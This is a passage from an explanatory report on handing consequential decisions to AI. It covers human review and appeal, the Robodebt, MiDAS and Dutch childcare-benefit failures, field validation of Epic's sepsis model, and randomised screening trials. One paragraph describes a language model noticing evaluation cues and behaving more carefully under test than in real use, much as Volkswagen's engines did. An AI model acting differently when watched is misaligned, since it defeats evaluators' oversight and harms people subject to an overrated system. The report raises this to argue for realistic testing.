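# Delegating consequential decisions to AI: evidence from real use, human review and appeal

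## What does it mean to delegate a consequential decision to AI?

A consequential decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, for example on their income, housing, work, credit, health or liberty. An organisation delegates such a decision to AI when it lets an AI system's output settle a case, or settle it unless a person steps in. The systems range from points formulas that would fit on a sheet of paper to large language models.

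Legislators define consequential decisions in much the same way. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It leaves out routine matters such as scheduling, advertising and customer-service triage. The act covers terms as well as outcomes, so it applies to a loan offer so expensive that it effectively denies the applicant credit, as well as to an outright refusal.

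A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a year. The system denies 2,000 of them, including 200 that it should have approved because the claimants met the rules.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the benefits office, the system estimates that a claimant earns too much (prediction) and marks the claim for refusal (recommendation). A person or a system then enters the refusal (decision), and no payment goes out (execution). Whether the office has delegated the decision depends on how the recommendation leads to a refusal being entered.

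### Advising, deciding by default, deciding alone

AI can play one of three roles at that point. It can advise, marking the claim but leaving it open until a clerk enters a decision. It can decide unless a person intervenes, so the refusal takes effect on Friday if no clerk has stopped it. Or it can decide alone, so the refusal goes out at once and nobody at the office looks at the case unless the claimant complains.

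A simple way to tell advice from a decision is to ask what happens when the clerk does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their account of human involvement on this question in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person a "gate" if the process needs that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process would run anyway but the person can redirect it. A widely used engineering scale from 2000 puts the two at adjacent levels. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the kind of role the human has, while the scale treats it as one more increment of automation. The benefits office example supports their argument, because a neglected file leads to a late answer if clerks must approve refusals, but to a refusal if they can only veto them.

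Policy documents usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "over" the loop. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in aggregate.

People use terms such as "human in the loop" differently, so the label alone is a poor guide to the person's role. In its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission used "human-over-the-loop" for a person in a supervisory role, which is closer to what others mean by "on the loop". A typical definition of "human in the loop" requires only human input "at some level", which *Humanwashing* (2026) dismisses as practically meaningless.

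The timing of human review matters more than the preposition used to describe it. A manager who reads the benefits office's logs every month may notice that refusals have jumped and have the system adjusted, which helps the next month's claimants. As Baum and Laux point out, a review that comes after decisions have taken effect can change only later decisions. In this example, the AI alone decided the claims that were refused before the manager's review.

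### How advice becomes the decision

A system meant to advise can end up making the decisions without anyone having chosen that change. In Poland's job centres, from 2014 until the government scrapped it in 2019, a scoring system sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Clerks had the final say, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that early on they overrode the system in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly lacked the time to consider a result in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Niklas writes that in many areas the computer became the ultimate decision-maker.

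A low override rate does not by itself show that clerks are careless, because it has to be compared with the tool's error rate. If a tool is right 99 times in 100, a careful clerk will overrule it about once in 100. In the invented office, 200 of the 2,000 denials were wrong, so a perfect reviewer would overturn those 200. A reviewer who agreed with 99 per cent of the denials would overturn only 20, leaving at least 180 wrong ones in place. Poland's low override rate is suspicious for another reason. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. It is hard to believe that offices with that opinion of the tool accepted 99 per cent of its results because they thought them correct.

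Police in Spain use VioGén, which scores the risk of further violence against a woman who has reported abuse, and the score determines what protection she gets. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces a 95 per cent figure to a study from 2014, so the number is old. Without a measure of how often the score was wrong, it is also unclear whether officers kept it because it was accurate or because they didn't scrutinise it.

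Sometimes the software makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or for enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year obtaining documents about the tool, reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Privacy International gives no figure for how often officials agree, so we can only infer that this design encourages agreement, though that is easy to infer when there is a backlog of cases.

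Time and paperwork only partly explain this, because even a clerk with plenty of both starts from what the screen shows. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decision. In the benefits office, a clerk who opens a file headed "undeclared income, refuse" is already looking for reasons to refuse or not to refuse, and may never ask whether the income exists. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own information shows it to be wrong, adds to the system's influence.

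The slide may also worsen over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is a position paper about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention, and argues that long use of such systems erodes the skills an overseer needs. The paper draws on other people's studies, some of them early. If its argument holds for benefits clerks, staff who once decided claims from scratch will be worse at spotting a bad refusal after three years of approving the system's decisions.

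Organisations can be mistaken about which role their own system plays. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement. Many of those employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

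An advisory system is therefore not automatically safer. A clerk who must click "approve" on every refusal and never exercises judgment is in the loop but, on Baum and Laux's account, provides no oversight. A trained person with a working veto and the time to use it may protect claimants better.

### Wrongful denials, wrongful grants and the baseline

A decision can wrongly deny someone who is entitled or wrongly grant something to someone who is not. The benefits office's 200 errors are all wrongful denials, and nobody can tell from its figures how many of the 8,000 grants are wrong. Real offices can easily end up in the same position, since people who receive money by mistake have little reason to report it. The two errors also trade off, because an office that sets its system to refuse only when confidence is very high will deny fewer entitled people but pay more people who are not entitled.

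Which error is worse depends on the decision. If a police risk score is too high, officers spend time on a woman who was in less danger than they thought, but if it is too low, a woman in danger goes without protection.

A single count of errors can produce several error rates. The 200 wrongful denials are 10 per cent of denials and 2 per cent of all claims. If every grant was correct, they also affect about 2.4 per cent of entitled claimants (200 out of 8,200), and a vendor could truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy even though one denial in ten was wrong.

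To decide whether to use the system, the office needs to compare these rates with a baseline, which is how well the existing process, usually human, handles the same cases. The system would halve the number of wrongful denials if clerks working alone would have wrongly denied 400 of these claimants, but quadruple it if they would have wrongly denied 50. The cases have to be the same because clerks who get only the difficult claims will make more mistakes than a system that gets the easy ones.

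*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) acknowledges that AI advice can improve low-quality decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. It frames the question as "relative to what baseline, for whom". Who is affected matters as much as the baseline. A system could cut wrongful denials from 400 to 200 and still wrongly deny mostly people with irregular wages. AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's state auditors found a similar pattern, in which single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the group that job centres did little to help.

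### What each safeguard can catch

Three safeguards help protect a claimant from a wrong result, and they catch different errors because they draw on different information. Field evidence, gathered before an office delegates the decision to AI, shows how the system performs on real cases, with its real users, in the setting where the office will use it. Human review happens while the system is in use, when a person checks an output and can change it. Appeal comes after the decision, when the affected person asks someone who can reverse it to reconsider.

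Suppose the benefits system wrongly counts student loans as income. This puts every student's claim at risk, but a clerk who sees one refusal may find nothing odd in it, because the total is over the limit. Someone who compares several hundred of the system's results with the correct answers will see that students are refused far too often. Field evidence is good for finding recurring errors but poor for finding rare ones, and it cannot reveal errors that begin after the test, such as those caused by a change in the benefit rules. Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger version of this point about AI agents, which can take more sequences of actions than any tester could list.

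Suppose the system misreads one scanned payslip and turns weekly wages of 190 into 1,900. A test sample will probably not contain that payslip, and if it does, the error will barely change the average. A clerk who opens the payslip will see the error immediately. Human review can find errors that are visible in a single case, provided the reviewer looks at the underlying document and not just the system's summary. The Colorado General Assembly included that condition in its definition of meaningful human review, which requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

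Some errors leave no trace in the file. If an employer has reported another person's wages under a claimant's number, the record is consistent and the clerk has no reason to doubt it. The claimant knows that she never worked there, but that knowledge enters the case only if she appeals. This is why *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects to discussions of oversight that centre on the operator. Its central question is whether the person subject to the judgment can still understand and question it.

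Appeal works only for people who notice the error and pursue it, and many cannot notice it. Eticas reports that 35 per cent of women knew their VioGén risk score. Privacy International found that the Home Office gave migrants no information about the existence of its tool. Others notice but do not complain, because a small loss may not be worth the trouble. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that algorithmic harm is usually small for each person but large in total, and that individual grievance procedures handle this kind of harm worst.

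Almost no one appeals a wrongful grant, because the person who could appeal has gained from the mistake. Colorado's right to human review also applies only after an adverse outcome. To find out how many of its 8,000 grants are wrong, the benefits office has to test for wrongful grants before it hands over the decision, or have its clerks review a sample of approvals as well as the refusals.

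## What went wrong when decisions were automated without evidence?

In the 2010s, Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands each automated part of their search for overpaid benefits. Each then demanded money from tens of thousands of people or more who did not owe it, or whose debts officials could not prove. Inquiries, audits and court cases have since established in detail what happened.

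These systems were simple. Australia used an arithmetic rule, Michigan used data-matching rules, and the Dutch tax authority used a risk score. Their error rates don't show how accurate today's AI is at tasks such as predicting sepsis or screening health-insurance claims. But the cases do show how organisations delegate decisions badly, and why wrong results can go uncorrected for years.

### Robodebt treated an average as a fact

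In Australia, a welfare recipient's payment for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but tax records usually give only a total for a longer period, often a year. Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used averages of these totals as fortnightly income. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved compensation for the victims, described how the scheme worked. The system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they did not supply enough information, they owed a debt under the scheme. The government then collected it by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts.

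Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for a later royal commission (a public inquiry with strong powers), wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unlikely to be accurate for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

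According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each.

It is harder to say how many of the debts were for the wrong amount. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records, so all of those debts were legally invalid. But some people with these debts may still have been overpaid. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose debt, when officials recalculated it without averaging, was at least as much as the government had taken from them.

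### MiDAS treated silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Claimants later sued, and a federal appeals court summarised their account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, asking among other things whether they had intentionally given false information. A claimant who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds.

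MiDAS also spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over all 13 weeks. If a worker earned US$6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job, the average was US$500 a week for the whole quarter. The worker therefore seemed to have had a job during the eight weeks of unemployment and to have lied about it.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A state review of some of those cases found that 93 per cent of the findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this figure covers only the cases in which the computer system made the determination, about 22,000 of them.

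The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also went through about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. It reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

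The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, and many employers were hard to persuade to provide one. A finding could therefore be overturned without the agency establishing that the claimant was innocent. The percentages show how often the state had accused someone of fraud without enough evidence, which is a serious error even when the person was overpaid.

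Michigan stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, nearly two years after it began. It finished reviewing fraud cases in August 2017, when it was refunding more than US$20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022, the state supreme court ruled that claimants could also seek damages, and a US$20 million settlement followed.

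### The Dutch tax authority reclaimed everything over small errors

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score each application's risk of containing mistakes. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications and could ask for documents and stop payments. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

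Many of the scandal's victims came from investigations by a separate anti-fraud team, so the algorithm's score cannot be blamed for every case. The team investigated whole childminding agencies, and when it suspected one, officials could stop payments to all the parents who used it.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, the authority reclaimed the whole year's childcare benefit if a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 would owe the full €10,000. Demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros.

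The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims and were still working through claims. Each victim was entitled to at least €30,000, for a minimum total of about €1.2 billion. The number of victims does not give the model's error rate, because the model never flagged many of them.

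### What a pilot would have shown

Robodebt was piloted in early 2015, according to Services Australia, which now runs the country's welfare payments. But a pilot produces useful field evidence only if someone compares the system's results with the correct answers, and for Robodebt that meant finding out what people had actually earned each fortnight.

The department was well placed to test the averaging rule before using it. For years it had matched tax data against reported income and used large discrepancies as a reason to open a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, and they got detailed payment information from employers when a recipient could not readily explain the difference. Running the rule on a few hundred closed files would have shown how often it produced a debt where officers had found none. The test would also have needed some discrepancies that officers had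 not selected for review, because they had picked the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and averaging would have looked more accurate on those files than it was overall.

Some warnings were also available without a pilot. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services questioned whether averaging was lawful, and a policy adviser wrote that the resulting debts might be wrong. Even a pilot helps only if the people who approve the system see its results. According to royal commission findings that Beach quotes, the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

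Michigan could have run MiDAS in shadow mode, recording its fraud findings on live cases without acting on them while staff investigated a sample. If 93 per cent of its findings were unsupported, a random sample of 50 would have contained about 46 or 47 unsupported ones. The state eventually carried out a similar review, but only after it had penalised the claimants.

The Dutch system would have needed a broader test. Comparing risk scores with the errors staff found could have shown whether the model flagged non-Dutch parents too often. But it would not have shown the harm done by the all-or-nothing rule, because a model can correctly detect that €200 is unaccounted for. Officials would also have had to follow each test case through to the final demand and check whether the amount made sense.

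### Where the human reviewers were

Under Robodebt, recipients had to investigate discrepancies that an officer would previously have investigated. An officer could require an employer to hand over wage records, but a former casual worker could only ask for them, sometimes years after leaving the job. The change saved the department labour, which let the scheme cover many more people than the old reviews had.

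In Michigan, MiDAS decided some cases with no human reviewer. The cases with staff involvement suggest that adding a person would not have been enough. Of the findings in those cases that had been reviewed by May 2017, 47.5 per cent were reversed, and most of the reversals involved averaged wages. A clerk who accepts the same faulty rule as the software will reach the same faulty result, however carefully they read the file. The reversal rate was 93 per cent for cases MiDAS decided alone, so staff may have caught some errors, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases.

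Dutch staff reviewed every high-scoring application, which in principle was the strongest arrangement of the three. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff were not told why an application had scored highly. An official who knows only that an application was rated risky has a reason to distrust the parent but no specific fact to check. The all-or-nothing rule also left even a sympathetic official little room to reduce the demand.

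### Why appeals did not stop the systems

All three systems made people prove that they had done nothing wrong. In Australia and Michigan, people could lose just by failing to respond. This reversed the normal burden of proof, under which a government that claims a debt or alleges fraud has to produce the evidence. It was hardest on people who had moved house, lost their paperwork or stopped checking an old account.

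Some Australians appealed and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. Each ruling helped the person who brought the case, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-tier rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the royal commission's finding that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. The government did not appeal, so it avoided publicity and the risk of a more authoritative ruling against it.

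The rulings also did not reliably reach the people who needed to act on them. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who ran the department's internal reviews told the royal commission that she had never read an important 2017 ruling that robodebts were not legally enforceable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's 2021 conclusion that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal or appealed so that a court could settle the question.

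In Michigan, many of the accused never appealed. The agency sent notices to online accounts, which people who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to check. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and some learned of the accusation only after that deadline, when the state took their tax refund.

Dutch parents could appeal to the courts, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who proved that almost all of their childcare costs were genuine could still lose the entire benefit. In October 2019, the court changed its position and ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. An appeal can fairly easily correct the misapplication of a rule, but correcting an unjust rule depends on judges being willing to reconsider it.

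### What the governments changed

Michigan changed its law so that the agency may not find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts. Many findings that involved staff also failed, so the change will protect claimants only if the employee looks for evidence beyond the discrepancy. The agency's director, Dale (2023), wrote that the agency had begun working with the consultancy Deloitte on a US$78 million replacement for the system.

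In 2020, the Netherlands made it possible to soften harsh repayment demands. It has published a register of government algorithms since December 2022, and in 2023 it gave its data protection authority a role in coordinating the supervision of algorithms. The register helps outsiders learn that a system exists, but an entry is not evidence that the system works.

Australia has compensated victims of Robodebt through two settlements of a class action. The first, in 2021, paid about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. About 125,000 people had registered, according to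 SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

People who had money taken from them based on averaging can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible for a fixed payment can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more, such as up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after a death to which a robodebt had materially contributed.

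Parliament passed a law in September 2026 exempting the payments from certain recovery arrangements, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the exemption would cover tax and income tests, and that victims would be paid before the end of 2026. But the court estimated that the last fixed payments would be made in February 2027 and the last individual ones in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

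Legal reform has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also called for a body to audit such systems, and for departments to track significant tribunal rulings so they could no longer overlook them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

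The Australian government consulted on a framework for regulating automated decision-making in federal agencies from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In July 2026 it was still promising to develop the framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require risk assessments, explanations and human accountability, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

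Two narrower measures are further along, though neither requires anyone to show that a system's decisions are correct. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, states that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision under that legislation. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the privacy law must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this requirement may apply even where a person makes the final decision.

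Australia has repeated part of the mistake. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that, for most of a year, an automated tool determined how much home support older people received, and staff could not override a result they believed to be wrong. The government agreed to a change only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate. Chaney objects that the change applies only to aged care, and only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

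## What does evidence from real use show that earlier tests cannot?

A modest test on ordinary cases would have exposed the faults in Robodebt and MiDAS. Other systems pass a test before launch and then perform much worse in use. One was a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly.

### The Epic sepsis model

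Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and staff could get an alert when the score passed a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5.

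Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only about 12 per cent involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67 per cent) of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, because only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

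Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health authorities use, and ignored scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

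Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had picked a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67 per cent of cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the update in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can refit it to data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026)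 tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

The new model is clearly better but still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

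Developers' own test results sometimes hold up in outside studies. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's tools. Three tools, including the original sepsis model, did worse than Epic had reported. But a tool that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79, nearly the same as the 0.80 Epic's figures had suggested. A hospital that has only the developer's figures cannot tell whether a tool will perform as well as reported.

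### Why a good score may not carry over

The simplest reason is that the patients are different. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs for the original sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, ranging from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people already very sick.

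Hospitals may record identical patients differently. One may use a broader diagnosis code than another, or report a blood test in different units, so the model receives different inputs. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had performed well in development. Its AUROC was 0.60 on 87,662 new deliveries, and rose to 0.75 after researchers refitted it to local data. An average can also hide poor results for particular groups. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a model on 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, its AUROC differed by 0.26 between demographic groups.

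Users also change how a tool works in practice. In Wong and colleagues' study, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, and another needed 37. If the first had used the second's setting, it would have missed many more patients with the same software. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) notes that a ranking affects which job applications recruiters see first. If a recruiter reads only the top ten, the software has in effect rejected the eleventh applicant, although a test of its ranking accuracy would treat tenth and eleventh place as nearly the same.

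A tool's outputs can also alter the data that researchers later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed new organ problems together with orders for antibiotics and a culture (a lab test for infection). If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ problems have another cause, the record meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that it did not distort the count much. But the old model had already been sending alerts, so the comparison cannot rule out a distortion that both models caused. A good model can also look bad if its warning that a patient may die leads to treatment that saves them, because the prediction then appears to have been wrong.

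Unlike a scoring formula, a large language model may recognise that it is being tested. Invented names and suspiciously tidy facts are clues that a case file is artificial, and models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation. If a model is more careful when it notices such clues, the test will overstate how careful the model is with real claimants. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Testing on real cases, in the same format as normal work, removes most of the clues.

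### Selective labels: the outcomes nobody sees

Some errors stay hidden however long a system runs. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, grants 700 and refuses 300. Two years later, 665 borrowers have repaid and 35 have not, but the bank cannot tell which of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. This is called the selective-labels problem because the decision determines which cases get a known outcome, or "label".

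The bank now wants to use these records to test an AI system. It can check the system's predictions for the 700 people who got loans. But if the system would have lent to 120 of the people the bank refused, the bank cannot tell from the records whether they would have repaid. If the system instead agrees with all 300 refusals, the records will contain no evidence that it was wrong, even if 200 of those people would have repaid. The test therefore cannot detect wrongful denials, the errors that harm applicants most.

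More records of the same kind will not help. The bank could instead lend to a random 50 of the people it would normally refuse. If 40 of them repay, roughly 240 of the 300 probably would have repaid. The bank loses money on the ten who default, which gives it a reason not to try this. The bank could also check how refused applicants fared with other lenders, or compare strict loan officers with lenient ones who handled similar applications. Both methods are cheaper but less reliable.

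The same gap limited what Australia's closed welfare files could show about averaging, and it affects medicine too. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of sepsis excludes cases that doctors never treated, so a model's score does not fall when it misses the same patients the doctors missed.

### From past cases to live ones

A test on past cases is the cheapest kind of evidence and usually the weakest. The organisation runs the system on old files and compares its outputs with the known outcomes. This puts nobody at risk and can be enough to reject a bad system. But it cannot show how staff will respond to the outputs, and any gaps in the files will affect the results. The evidence is stronger when a hospital runs the test on its own patients' records than when the developer runs it on data it has chosen.

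In shadow mode, a system runs on current cases, with all their delays and missing fields, but nobody sees its outputs. Wong and colleagues could compare two sepsis models on the same patients because the hospitals kept the old model running silently after the new one took over the alerts. Hiding the outputs prevents them from influencing the outcome, but it also means researchers cannot learn what staff would do with them. Shadow mode also leaves the selective-labels problem in place, because the existing process still determines who gets a loan. AI agents are harder to run in shadow mode because an agent needs to see the results of each action before it takes the next one, and simulated results may reveal that it is in a test.

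In a supervised pilot, the AI's outputs affect real cases while people check them closely. The organisation learns whether staff follow the advice, ignore it or find ways around it, and how long the checking takes. It does not learn what would have happened without the system. If a benefits office makes fewer wrongful refusals during a pilot, the cause may be the AI, the extra attention from staff or a month of easier claims. Good results may also disappear once the checking stops.

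A randomised trial solves this problem by randomly assigning cases to the new process or the old one. If there are enough cases, the two groups will be similar even in ways that nobody measured, so the process is the likely cause of any substantial difference in results. But trials are slow and expensive, test one version of a system in one setting, and can be too small to detect rare harms.

Monitoring after launch can cover far more cases than a trial, and it is the only way to notice problems that begin later. It is weaker evidence of cause and effect, so it is best treated as a supplement to a trial. In Germany, the PRAIM study followed 463,094 women in routine breast screening. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The study did not assign women at random, so some of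 that difference may have come from differences between the women or radiologists in the two groups.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could pick out the scans that needed two radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. They followed the women for two years, and *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026.

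Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists viewed after reading the scan without the marks. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1 per cent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

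The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Counting them helps overcome the problem of selective labels. A woman with a clear result does not get a biopsy, but if the radiologist missed a cancer, it will often become apparent within a couple of years.

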